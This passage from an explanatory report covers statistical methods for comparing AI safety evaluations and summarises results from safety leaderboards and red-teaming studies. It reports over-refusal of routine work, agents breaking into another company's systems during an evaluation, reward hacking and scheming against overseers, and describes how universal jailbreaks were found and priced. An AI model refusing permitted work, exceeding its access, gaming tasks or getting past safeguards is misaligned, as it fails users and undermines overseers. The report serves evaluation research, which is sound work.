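√(0.09 × 0.91/500 + 0.12 × 0.88/500) = 0.0194

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points. Because it includes zero, the tester would conclude that chance could explain the gap.

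This ignores the fact that both assistants faced the same items. Some requests are hard for almost any system to handle safely, and an unlucky draw of hard items raises both rates together without affecting the gap much. The 35 items on which both failed and the 430 on which neither did say nothing about which assistant is safer. All the evidence is in the other 35 items, of which B alone failed 25 and A alone failed 10. Write b for the 25, c for the 10 and n for the 500. The gap is (b − c)/n = 0.03, and its standard error is

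√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(35 − 0.45) / 500 = 0.0118

The paired 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.017, which is the chance that 35 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10. A tester who used a different set of items for each assistant would need about 1,360 items per assistant, instead of 500, to reach the same precision.

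Pairing helps because the assistants tend to fail on the same items. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about five, and the paired and unpaired intervals would be almost identical. The tester also needs the item-by-item results. A reader who sees only "9%" and "12%" on a leaderboard cannot calculate the paired interval, and separate intervals for the two scores (about 6.5–11.5% and 9.2–14.8%) would overlap, wrongly suggesting that the data cannot distinguish the assistants. When a tester runs each item several times, they subtract one assistant's unsafe rate from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error from the 500 differences.

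### These items, or items like them

An interval also needs a stated target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the exact items in a test, from "generalised accuracy", the score on all items of that kind.

Suppose a system always responds unsafely to the same 50 of 500 test items and never to the rest. Its unsafe rate on those 500 items is exactly 10%, because another run would give the same result. But its unsafe rate on similar items is 10% give or take 2.6 points, and more runs on the same items would not narrow that range, because a different sample of 500 might have contained more or fewer items it fails on.

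Now imagine a system with a 10% chance of failing on every item. One run of the 500 items again gives a margin of 2.6 points, but ten runs cut it to about 0.8. In general, with n items and K runs of each, the variance of the score is

- within-item variance / (K × n) for these items;
- (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n for items like them.

The two imaginary systems also need different fixes. A developer can study the 50 items that always cause failure and fix what they have in common, but has no such list for a system that fails unpredictably. This is why researchers at Princeton University want testers to report run-to-run variation for each task.

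The paired interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points estimates the gap between A and B across all items like the 500 in the test. If each assistant always gave the same response to the same item, the gap on the 500 items themselves would be exactly 3 points. Most users of a comparison care about the gap across all such items, because real requests will differ from those in the test.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that AI testers seldom use. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers an item correctly satisfies

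log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

The analyst estimates one ability for each model and treats the difficulties of the test items as random draws from a bell curve. All the models' answers help to estimate each item's difficulty, so the method can use information that is lost in a plain average.

NIST's *New Report* summarises a trial of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the common method of averaging all the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √n gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Those intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, but running each item several times narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further, with similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of models differed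 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A tester could therefore correctly report that one model beat another on this test, but still lack good evidence that it would win on a fresh set of similar questions.

GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the benchmark's questions were for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had almost the same average score, about 83%, but the scores varied in different ways. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question. On questions about whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions.

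The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as that difficulty follows a bell curve. NIST says analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data. Such checks are informative on its three benchmarks, which measure ability, because models fail often enough on them. A safety test with five failures in 500 items provides much less evidence for checking the assumptions, so the narrower interval is less trustworthy.

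### Clustered items and many comparisons

The calculations so far treat the 500 items as independent, but testers often write a smaller number of requests and reword each one several times. If the 500 items are really 100 requests in five wordings each, an assistant that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle others. The true variance is larger than the formula gives by a factor of about

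1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation, within a request, between the differences in the two assistants' results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the variance triples, and the interval for the gap between A and B widens to between −1.0 and 7.0 points. Any correlation above about 0.17 would bring zero back inside the interval. The simplest safeguard is to average over the wordings and analyse the 100 requests as the units. Another is to add a term to the statistical model that all responses to the same prompt share, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does in a study that gave models the same safety questions under several conditions.

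A tester who compares many systems is likely to find some differences by chance alone. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally safe, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about two "significant" differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, the tester accepts a difference only if the probability of one at least that large arising by chance is below about 0.001. The gap between A and B, with a probability of 0.017, would be convincing if the tester had set out to compare only those two, but not if it were the most striking of 45.

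Bonferroni is strict, so testers who can tolerate a few false alarms often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report. The tester ranks the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports the differences with that probability or a smaller one. With probabilities of 0.003, 0.012, 0.017, 0.041 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the tester reports the first three differences. Under Bonferroni, the tester would report only the first. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for its main tests and labels the remaining analyses exploratory.

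Making fewer comparisons also helps. A buyer who only wants to know whether any of nine products is safer than the current one needs nine comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other. Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several systems with a single baseline.

### When a system never fails

A system may respond safely to every item in a test. Its unsafe rate is then 0%, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. As with repeated tries, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the true unsafe rate. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

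n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

For a small failure rate p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound after n items without a failure is about 3/n. After 500 items without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If users sent a million requests like those in the test, that would mean up to 6,000 unsafe responses. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 items without a failure.

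A system with no failures in 3,000 items and one with none in 300 have the same score, but the upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.1% and 1%. The higher bound reflects the smaller test and does not show that the second system is less safe. When failures are this rare, even a visible gap between two systems may be due to chance. If A fails on none of 500 shared items and B fails on five, all five failures would fall on the same system about 6% of the time even if both systems were equally likely to fail.

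The bound assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only 75% of unsafe responses when checked against human labels, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.75 × n), which is 0.8% for 500 items. Repeated runs are a weak substitute for new items. Ten runs of 50 items with no failures produce 500 responses, but if the system behaves consistently across runs, the effective sample is only 50 items and the bound is about 6%.

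### Showing that two systems are equally safe

Developers often want to show that a new version is no worse than the old one, but a significance test that finds no significant difference does not prove this. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, words this kind of result more carefully. It uses Dunnett's test to compare language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and reports no evidence of a difference for four of the models, which is a weaker claim than saying they are as good as Gemini.

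A poor test makes "no significant difference" easy to obtain. Suppose a developer runs two versions on the same 50 items and the versions disagree on 7% of them, as A and B did. Only those three or four items are informative, and McNemar's test cannot reach significance with fewer than six. The developer would almost always find no significant difference, however much worse the new version was on those items.

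A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer first states a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the unsafe rate, and then has to show that the true increase is smaller. The upper end of the 90% interval for the increase must fall below the margin, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing a version at 5%. An equivalence test also checks for a decrease, so the whole interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. This test suits a tester who wants to claim that two systems are interchangeable. Non-inferiority is enough for a release decision, because it is acceptable for the new version to be safer.

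The 90% interval for B's unsafe rate minus A's runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. B passes as non-inferior to A with a margin of 5 points, even though it is significantly worse, but fails with a margin of 2 points. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing the data could get either result, so the developer should fix it in advance and justify it by the harm at stake. A one-point increase in the unsafe rate may be tolerable for rude replies but unacceptable for help with nerve agents.

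Small margins need large tests. If the two versions are in fact equally safe and disagree on a share d of items, the number of shared items that gives an 80% chance of passing is about

n = d × (1.645 + 0.84)² / margin²

With d = 0.07, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,100 items and a margin of 1 point about 4,300. Even then, passing the test at every release does not guarantee that safety will hold over time, because five versions in a row could each be slightly less than a point worse than the one before, leaving the fifth nearly five points worse than the original. Drug researchers call this biocreep. A developer can prevent it by comparing every new version with the same early one, which means keeping that version available and running it again whenever the test changes.

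## Comparing systems that draw the line in different places

An assistant that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of 0% but is useless. In a milder case, *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of filters for text and other media, gave the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B a fairly high safety score of 80.3 but the worst usefulness score, 34.5, because the model also flagged many harmless items. A low unsafe rate may come from a strict cut-off or from an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out which, a tester must also send harmless requests and count how many the system blocks.

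### Misses and false alarms

A filter makes an error when it lets a harmful request through (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm). Its hit rate is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. These are the TPR and FPR used earlier for judges, applied here to the system under test. For a model that refuses requests itself, a false alarm is an over-refusal.

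Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 8% of the harmless ones, while filter B blocks 80% and 1%.

| | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 100 | 79,920 | 1.1% |
| Filter B | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |

A stops 100 more harmful requests than B but also blocks 69,930 more harmless ones, or about 699 for each additional harmful request stopped. A is therefore the better choice only if one miss does more damage than about 699 false alarms. A test with only harmful requests would leave out the false alarms and rank A first, since A misses half as many harmful requests as B.

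The break-even point also depends on how common harmful requests are. If π is the harmful share of requests, A is better when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (0.07 / 0.10) × (1 − π) / π

where 0.07 is the gap between the filters' false-alarm rates and 0.10 is the gap between their hit rates. With π = 0.001 the right-hand side is 699. If one request in ten were harmful, it would be only 6.3, and most operators would choose A.

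Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't show which type of error a system makes, and it depends on π, the share of items that are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models as content moderators on about 200 items from each of seven existing safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar accuracies of 83% and 85%, but Gemma flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give accuracies of about 73% for Gemma and 94% for GPT-4.1 mini.

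### The ROC curve

Lowering a filter's cut-off raises both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, and each point is called an operating point. Random guessing produces a diagonal line because it blocks equal shares of harmful and harmless requests. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect filter.

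The figures for filters A and B cover only one cut-off each. To estimate the results at other cut-offs, suppose that each filter's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. If B's operator lowered its cut-off until it also blocked 8% of harmless requests, B would catch about 96% of harmful ones, compared with A's 90%. If A's operator raised its cut-off until it blocked only 1% of harmless requests, A would catch about 64% of harmful ones, compared with B's 80%. On this assumption, B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and A misses fewer only because its cut-off is stricter. An operator whose priority is avoiding misses would then do better to buy B and lower its cut-off.

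### Choosing a method of comparison

When both systems have adjustable scores and the tester knows how many false alarms users will tolerate, the fairest method is to fix the false-alarm rate and compare hit rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions in a model's input, reports hit rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The rates are low because most real prompts are harmless, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. The chosen rate affects the result considerably. In the developer's own test of *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a filter for conversations, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% increased the filter's hit rate from 78.6% to 88.6% on one set of items.

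Comparing systems at their default cut-offs is less fair. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used filters, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, did best with a cut-off near 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. A strict limit on false alarms requires many harmless test items. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, had 362, so about four items determined where its 1% limit fell.

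A tester who does not know the operating point can compare whole curves. If one system's curve is above the other's everywhere, that system is better no matter how serious each kind of error is or how common harmful requests are. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on the operating point, and the area under the curve can mislead because it includes false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal activity. All the trained detectors had areas above 0.96, but hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate varied by up to 34 percentage points from one model to another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a detector with a high area can also miss most prompts from one family of attacks. A compromise is the partial area, which covers only a tolerable range of false-alarm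 rates, such as 0–10%.

Reporting both error rates requires no agreement on how serious each error is, but it ranks two systems only if one is at least as good on both. Weighting the errors by seriousness always produces a ranking, which is fair if the weights suit the intended use. Some scores have weights that are easy to overlook. Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.82 for filter A and 0.79 for filter B, so A ranks higher. J weights the two rates equally, so when one request in 1,000 is harmful, a single miss counts as much as 999 false alarms.

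### Systems without an adjustable score

Some filters are language models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe". If testers can see the probability the model assigns to "unsafe", they can use it as a score and draw a curve, as *TWGuard* (2026) does for a filter adapted to Taiwan. This works less well for models that reason before answering, because their scores cluster near 0 or 1, leaving few useful cut-offs in between.

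If only one of the two systems is adjustable, the tester can set it to the other's false-alarm rate. In *BioFirewall*, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28% of hazardous records with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At that same rate, an adjustable gate caught 92% of them. The tester also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a detection. For Claude Sonnet 5, counting refusals as detections raised the detection rate from 2% to 83% and the false-alarm rate from zero to 38%.

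If neither system is adjustable, the tester can report each system's miss and false-alarm rates, along with the break-even point at which the two systems are equally good. Filters A and B break even if one miss is as bad as 699 false alarms. Readers can then compare the systems using their own view of how bad each type of error is.

### FORTRESS

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) to measure both errors. It pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contained harmful content. Three language models answer these questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score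 is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

Among 26 models, those with low risk scores usually refused more harmless prompts.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

This trade-off is not rigid, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did relatively badly on both scores. The harmless prompts may also be too easy. One adversarial prompt asks for a modernised version of a famous robbery, including how the robbers disable the security systems, while its harmless partner asks only for an account of the robbery. A model could tell many such pairs apart by noticing the elaborate wording of the attack, without judging the harm.

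The current leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, has a bigger problem: a company can lower its risk score by filtering prompts more aggressively, without raising its over-refusal score. Some companies run filters that block a prompt before the model responds. Fortress gives a blocked adversarial prompt a harm score of zero, but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. The newest entries include GPT 6.2 Astra at 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon at 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 15.6, but the board gives over-refusal scores only for older models.

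This rule could hide a large share of false alarms. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured filter blocks and model refusals separately on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The FORTRESS rule would count only the 6.2%.

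### Strict systems that discriminate poorly

Other recent tests suggest that many systems differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, often with alarming vocabulary, and 46 concealed a hazard, such as a toxin's sequence in an attached file. The systems refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across systems, as would be expected if all of them reacted to similar surface wording with different strictness. However, the test is deliberately hard, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would accept every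 routine task.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) builds three requests from each of 430 software vulnerabilities: analyse the flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write a working exploit. Security experts graded each proof of concept by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable attack. The main analysis counts requests to analyse a flaw and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59–64% of the risky tasks whose success the researchers could check.

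The overall score in this test is equivalent to Youden's J. A simple rule that allows every analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733, and no model beat it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with 0.724. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 0.55 but made very different errors. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the risky requests, while Opus 4.8 helped with more of both the risky and harmless requests and completed 22% of the checkable risky tasks.

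*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design, using sets of three similar prompts. In each set, one prompt concerned a harmless human protein, one a borderline target and one a "dual-use" target, such as a toxin. The table gives Youden's J for six of the models, first with the dual-use prompts as the harmful set and then with 15 separate prompts that openly seek harm instead.

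| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

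Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it barely distinguished harmless from dual-use prompts. Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless prompts than Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra strictness had no benefit on this test. Gemini's position depends on whether the dual-use prompts count as harmful. They mention legitimate research purposes, so some people would consider it right to answer them.

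### Which harmless requests to include

The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on several over-refusal tests. On average, the models refused 6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12% of those in XSTest, which was written by hand, and 40% of those in the paper's own set. The last figure is high partly because the researchers had language models write harmless requests that looked dangerous, then kept only those that at least one model in a pool refused.

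Hard prompts like these help to separate recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the recent models it tested refused at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15–45% of FalseReject prompts. Neither test measures how often ordinary users meet a refusal, though. A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on the prompts used to test it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's filters, the rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% on harder ones from GPQA. A buyer who wants to know how many harmless requests a filter will block should therefore test it on a sample of their own traffic.

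### Different cut-offs for different uses

Suppose the operator of a children's tutor considers one miss as bad as 5,000 false alarms, because a child whose question is blocked can ask a teacher. If each false alarm counts as one unit, then with the traffic in the earlier example, filter A's errors add up to 579,920 units and filter B's to 1,009,990. The operator of a tool for security researchers might consider a miss only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, because its users already have expertise and need answers to do their jobs. A's total is then 84,920 units and B's is 19,990. The tutor's operator should choose A and the research tool's operator B, unless they can adjust the cut-offs.

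False alarms can make people less safe. Saebo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models. Scale AI likewise criticises safety tests that count every refusal as a success, because such tests ignore defenders who are denied help. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer assistant open to everyone needs a different standard from a platform that serves only verified scientists.

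Others reply that some limits should apply everywhere. Saebo and colleagues let the boundary for proofs of concept vary with the tester's tolerance for risk, but require models to refuse exploit requests at every setting. Weidener and colleagues expect any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of their openly harmful prompts. Eight of the 19 models they tested did so, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused about 1%.

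One reason for fixed limits is that users can lie about who they are. When Saebo and colleagues added a claimed purpose to the requests, such as coursework or a security test for a client, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the claim. A looser cut-off is easier to defend when the operator verifies its users. People will still disagree about where to set the fixed limits, since professional security testers legally write exploits with their clients' consent. To respect both positions, evaluators could require every system to refuse a short list of agreed requests, then compare those that pass by how serious each type of error would be in the intended use.

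## What public head-to-head tests have found

In 2024, buyers could seldom find published results for two leading models on the same safety test. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for existing results for 24 prominent models on five public safety benchmarks. For 13 of the models, neither the developers nor the benchmarks' creators had published a result on any of the five, and no model had results on all five. The researchers then ran every model on every benchmark.

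The benchmarks ranged from 100 blunt harmful requests to 58,492 questions about social bias. The results could show how 2024 models compared on those items, but the items were public, so developers could train later models on them. Several later projects have kept at least some items private or added attacks meant to bypass safeguards.

### Grades and the resilience gap

AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a practice set of prompts for developers and a hidden official set. As Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate Security*, each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on the share of its responses that break none of the benchmark's rules.

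MLCommons sets most of the grade boundaries relative to reference systems. In version 1.0, a system is Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and Poor if it gives more than three times as many. Excellent instead requires fewer than one violating response in 1,000. If 4% of the reference's responses are violating, a system with a rate of 5% is Good. If MLCommons adopted a better reference with a rate of 1%, the same system would become Poor. Grades are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark.

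MLCommons also measures how far a system's safety falls when users try to get round its safeguards. The tester sends requests with and without a standard set of attacks, has the same judge score both sets of responses, and calculates

resilience gap = safe rate in ordinary conditions − safe rate under attack

In a draft version from October 2025, the average safe rate of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower grade, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The average safe rate of five models that accept images as well as text fell by 25.27 points.

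A system can be unsafe even if its safe rate drops only slightly under attack. A system that falls from 99% to 85% has a larger gap (14 points) than one that falls from 70% to 65% (5 points), but it is safer in both conditions. A buyer who expects attacks should look first at the safe rate under attack.

The draft supports a claim about open-weight models as a group, but it cannot help anyone choose between products, because MLCommons tested only open-weight models and did not name them. MLCommons also took the text prompts from the practice set, so any developer that had trained on them would have a higher ordinary score, which could widen the gap. The average unsafe rates given earlier for version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark imply a gap of only 7.6 points. This smaller gap is weak evidence of progress, because MLCommons had planned a more accurate judge and a wider range of attacks for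 that version.

### The price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, names the models it tests and estimates what it would cost to break each one. In July 2026 it compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. A computer chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced attacker chose them for the other 500.

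Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's goals, because an attacker could then reuse it for most requests of that kind. Their judge missed about 24% of real successes, so an attack's true success rate probably had to be above 75% to qualify.

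| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expert attacks were universal far more often than random ones, at 77% compared with 6.3% for Grok and 46% compared with 1.8% for Gemini. But both kinds of attack tended to succeed most against the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations (two models and five domains).

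The models differed much less without attacks. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain form, Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none. A test using only plain requests would have missed most of the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI calculated the cost of a universal jailbreak in two ways. The first, which gives the $58 and $278 figures, divides its spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The second estimates the cost to an attacker who tries each candidate on eight goals, spends more only on promising ones, and stops at the first that proves reliable. It also adjusts for attacks that are near-copies of each other. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102–206 for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini in the four domains where FAR.AI found any. Changing the assumptions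 greatly affected the costs but never the order of the models. Without the eight-goal check, for example, the median cost across domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24 and calls cyber its weakest domain. On the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested", but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

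### What finding nothing shows

For the two models in which it found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimated a lower bound on the average cost of finding one, since it could not divide its spending by zero. The reasoning is the same as for a system that never fails a test. If 1,000 randomly assembled attacks include no universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks are universal. An attacker trying them at random would therefore need at least 333 attempts on average to find one. Multiplying that minimum number of attempts by the cost of checking each attack gives the lower bound, which Timm and colleagues put at about $14,200 per domain.

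The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 attempts. The true average could also be far higher, or a universal jailbreak of this kind might not exist.

When a test finds no failures, the size of the bound mostly reflects the amount of testing. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound in biology as Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI found no failures there either. The test therefore separates the two models that broke from the two that didn't, but it cannot show whether Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. The bound comes from the second method, so the fair comparison is with Grok's $102–206. That makes the gap at least 69-fold in every domain where Grok broke.

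The more serious limitation is that all 1,500 attacks were static, meaning that the researchers fixed them in advance. A real attacker can see how a system responds and adjust. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do this automatically because they cost too much to run on this scale, but acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress. The results may therefore overstate the safety of the strongest systems most. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, for example, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute found the one for cyber misuse mentioned earlier. The two groups may have tested different versions of the safeguards, but withstanding static attacks does not rule out a successful adaptive one.

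FAR.AI's test also left out harmless requests, so it could not measure how often the strongest safeguards block ordinary users. Anthropic's service blocked all the plain harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 could respond. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). FAR.AI's biology result for Claude therefore applies to a stricter configuration than the one customers had a few weeks later.

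The results firmly support the narrower claim that, in July 2026, static attacks built largely from public techniques could reliably get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four domains, while two competitors withstood the same attacks. FAR.AI argues that this matters even to people who use the stronger models, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the costs are for obtaining a detailed answer, not necessarily a correct one.

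### Break rates per attempt

Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses a simpler unit. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and it covers 54 models in each domain. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations. Another of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

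| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These differences would narrow against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried a chemical request 50 times would break Astra's safeguards at least once about 51% of the time and Neon's about 95%, so a fourfold difference on one attempt would become less than twofold. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

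Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders cannot check whether the items are fair. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. In December it added a score for a version of the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that carries the name of Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet.

Many of the attacks come from public contests where people try to break models without knowing which one they face. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the new contest had $300,000 in prizes. In the round held from 16 to 27 November, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

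A contest's break rate depends heavily on who enters. One of the tracker's tallies covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. A model might therefore look safer because more of its messages came from beginners. This makes contest rates better for comparing models within a round than between rounds.

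### Testing by rivals and by a government

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed against their users or developers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviors such as flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight.

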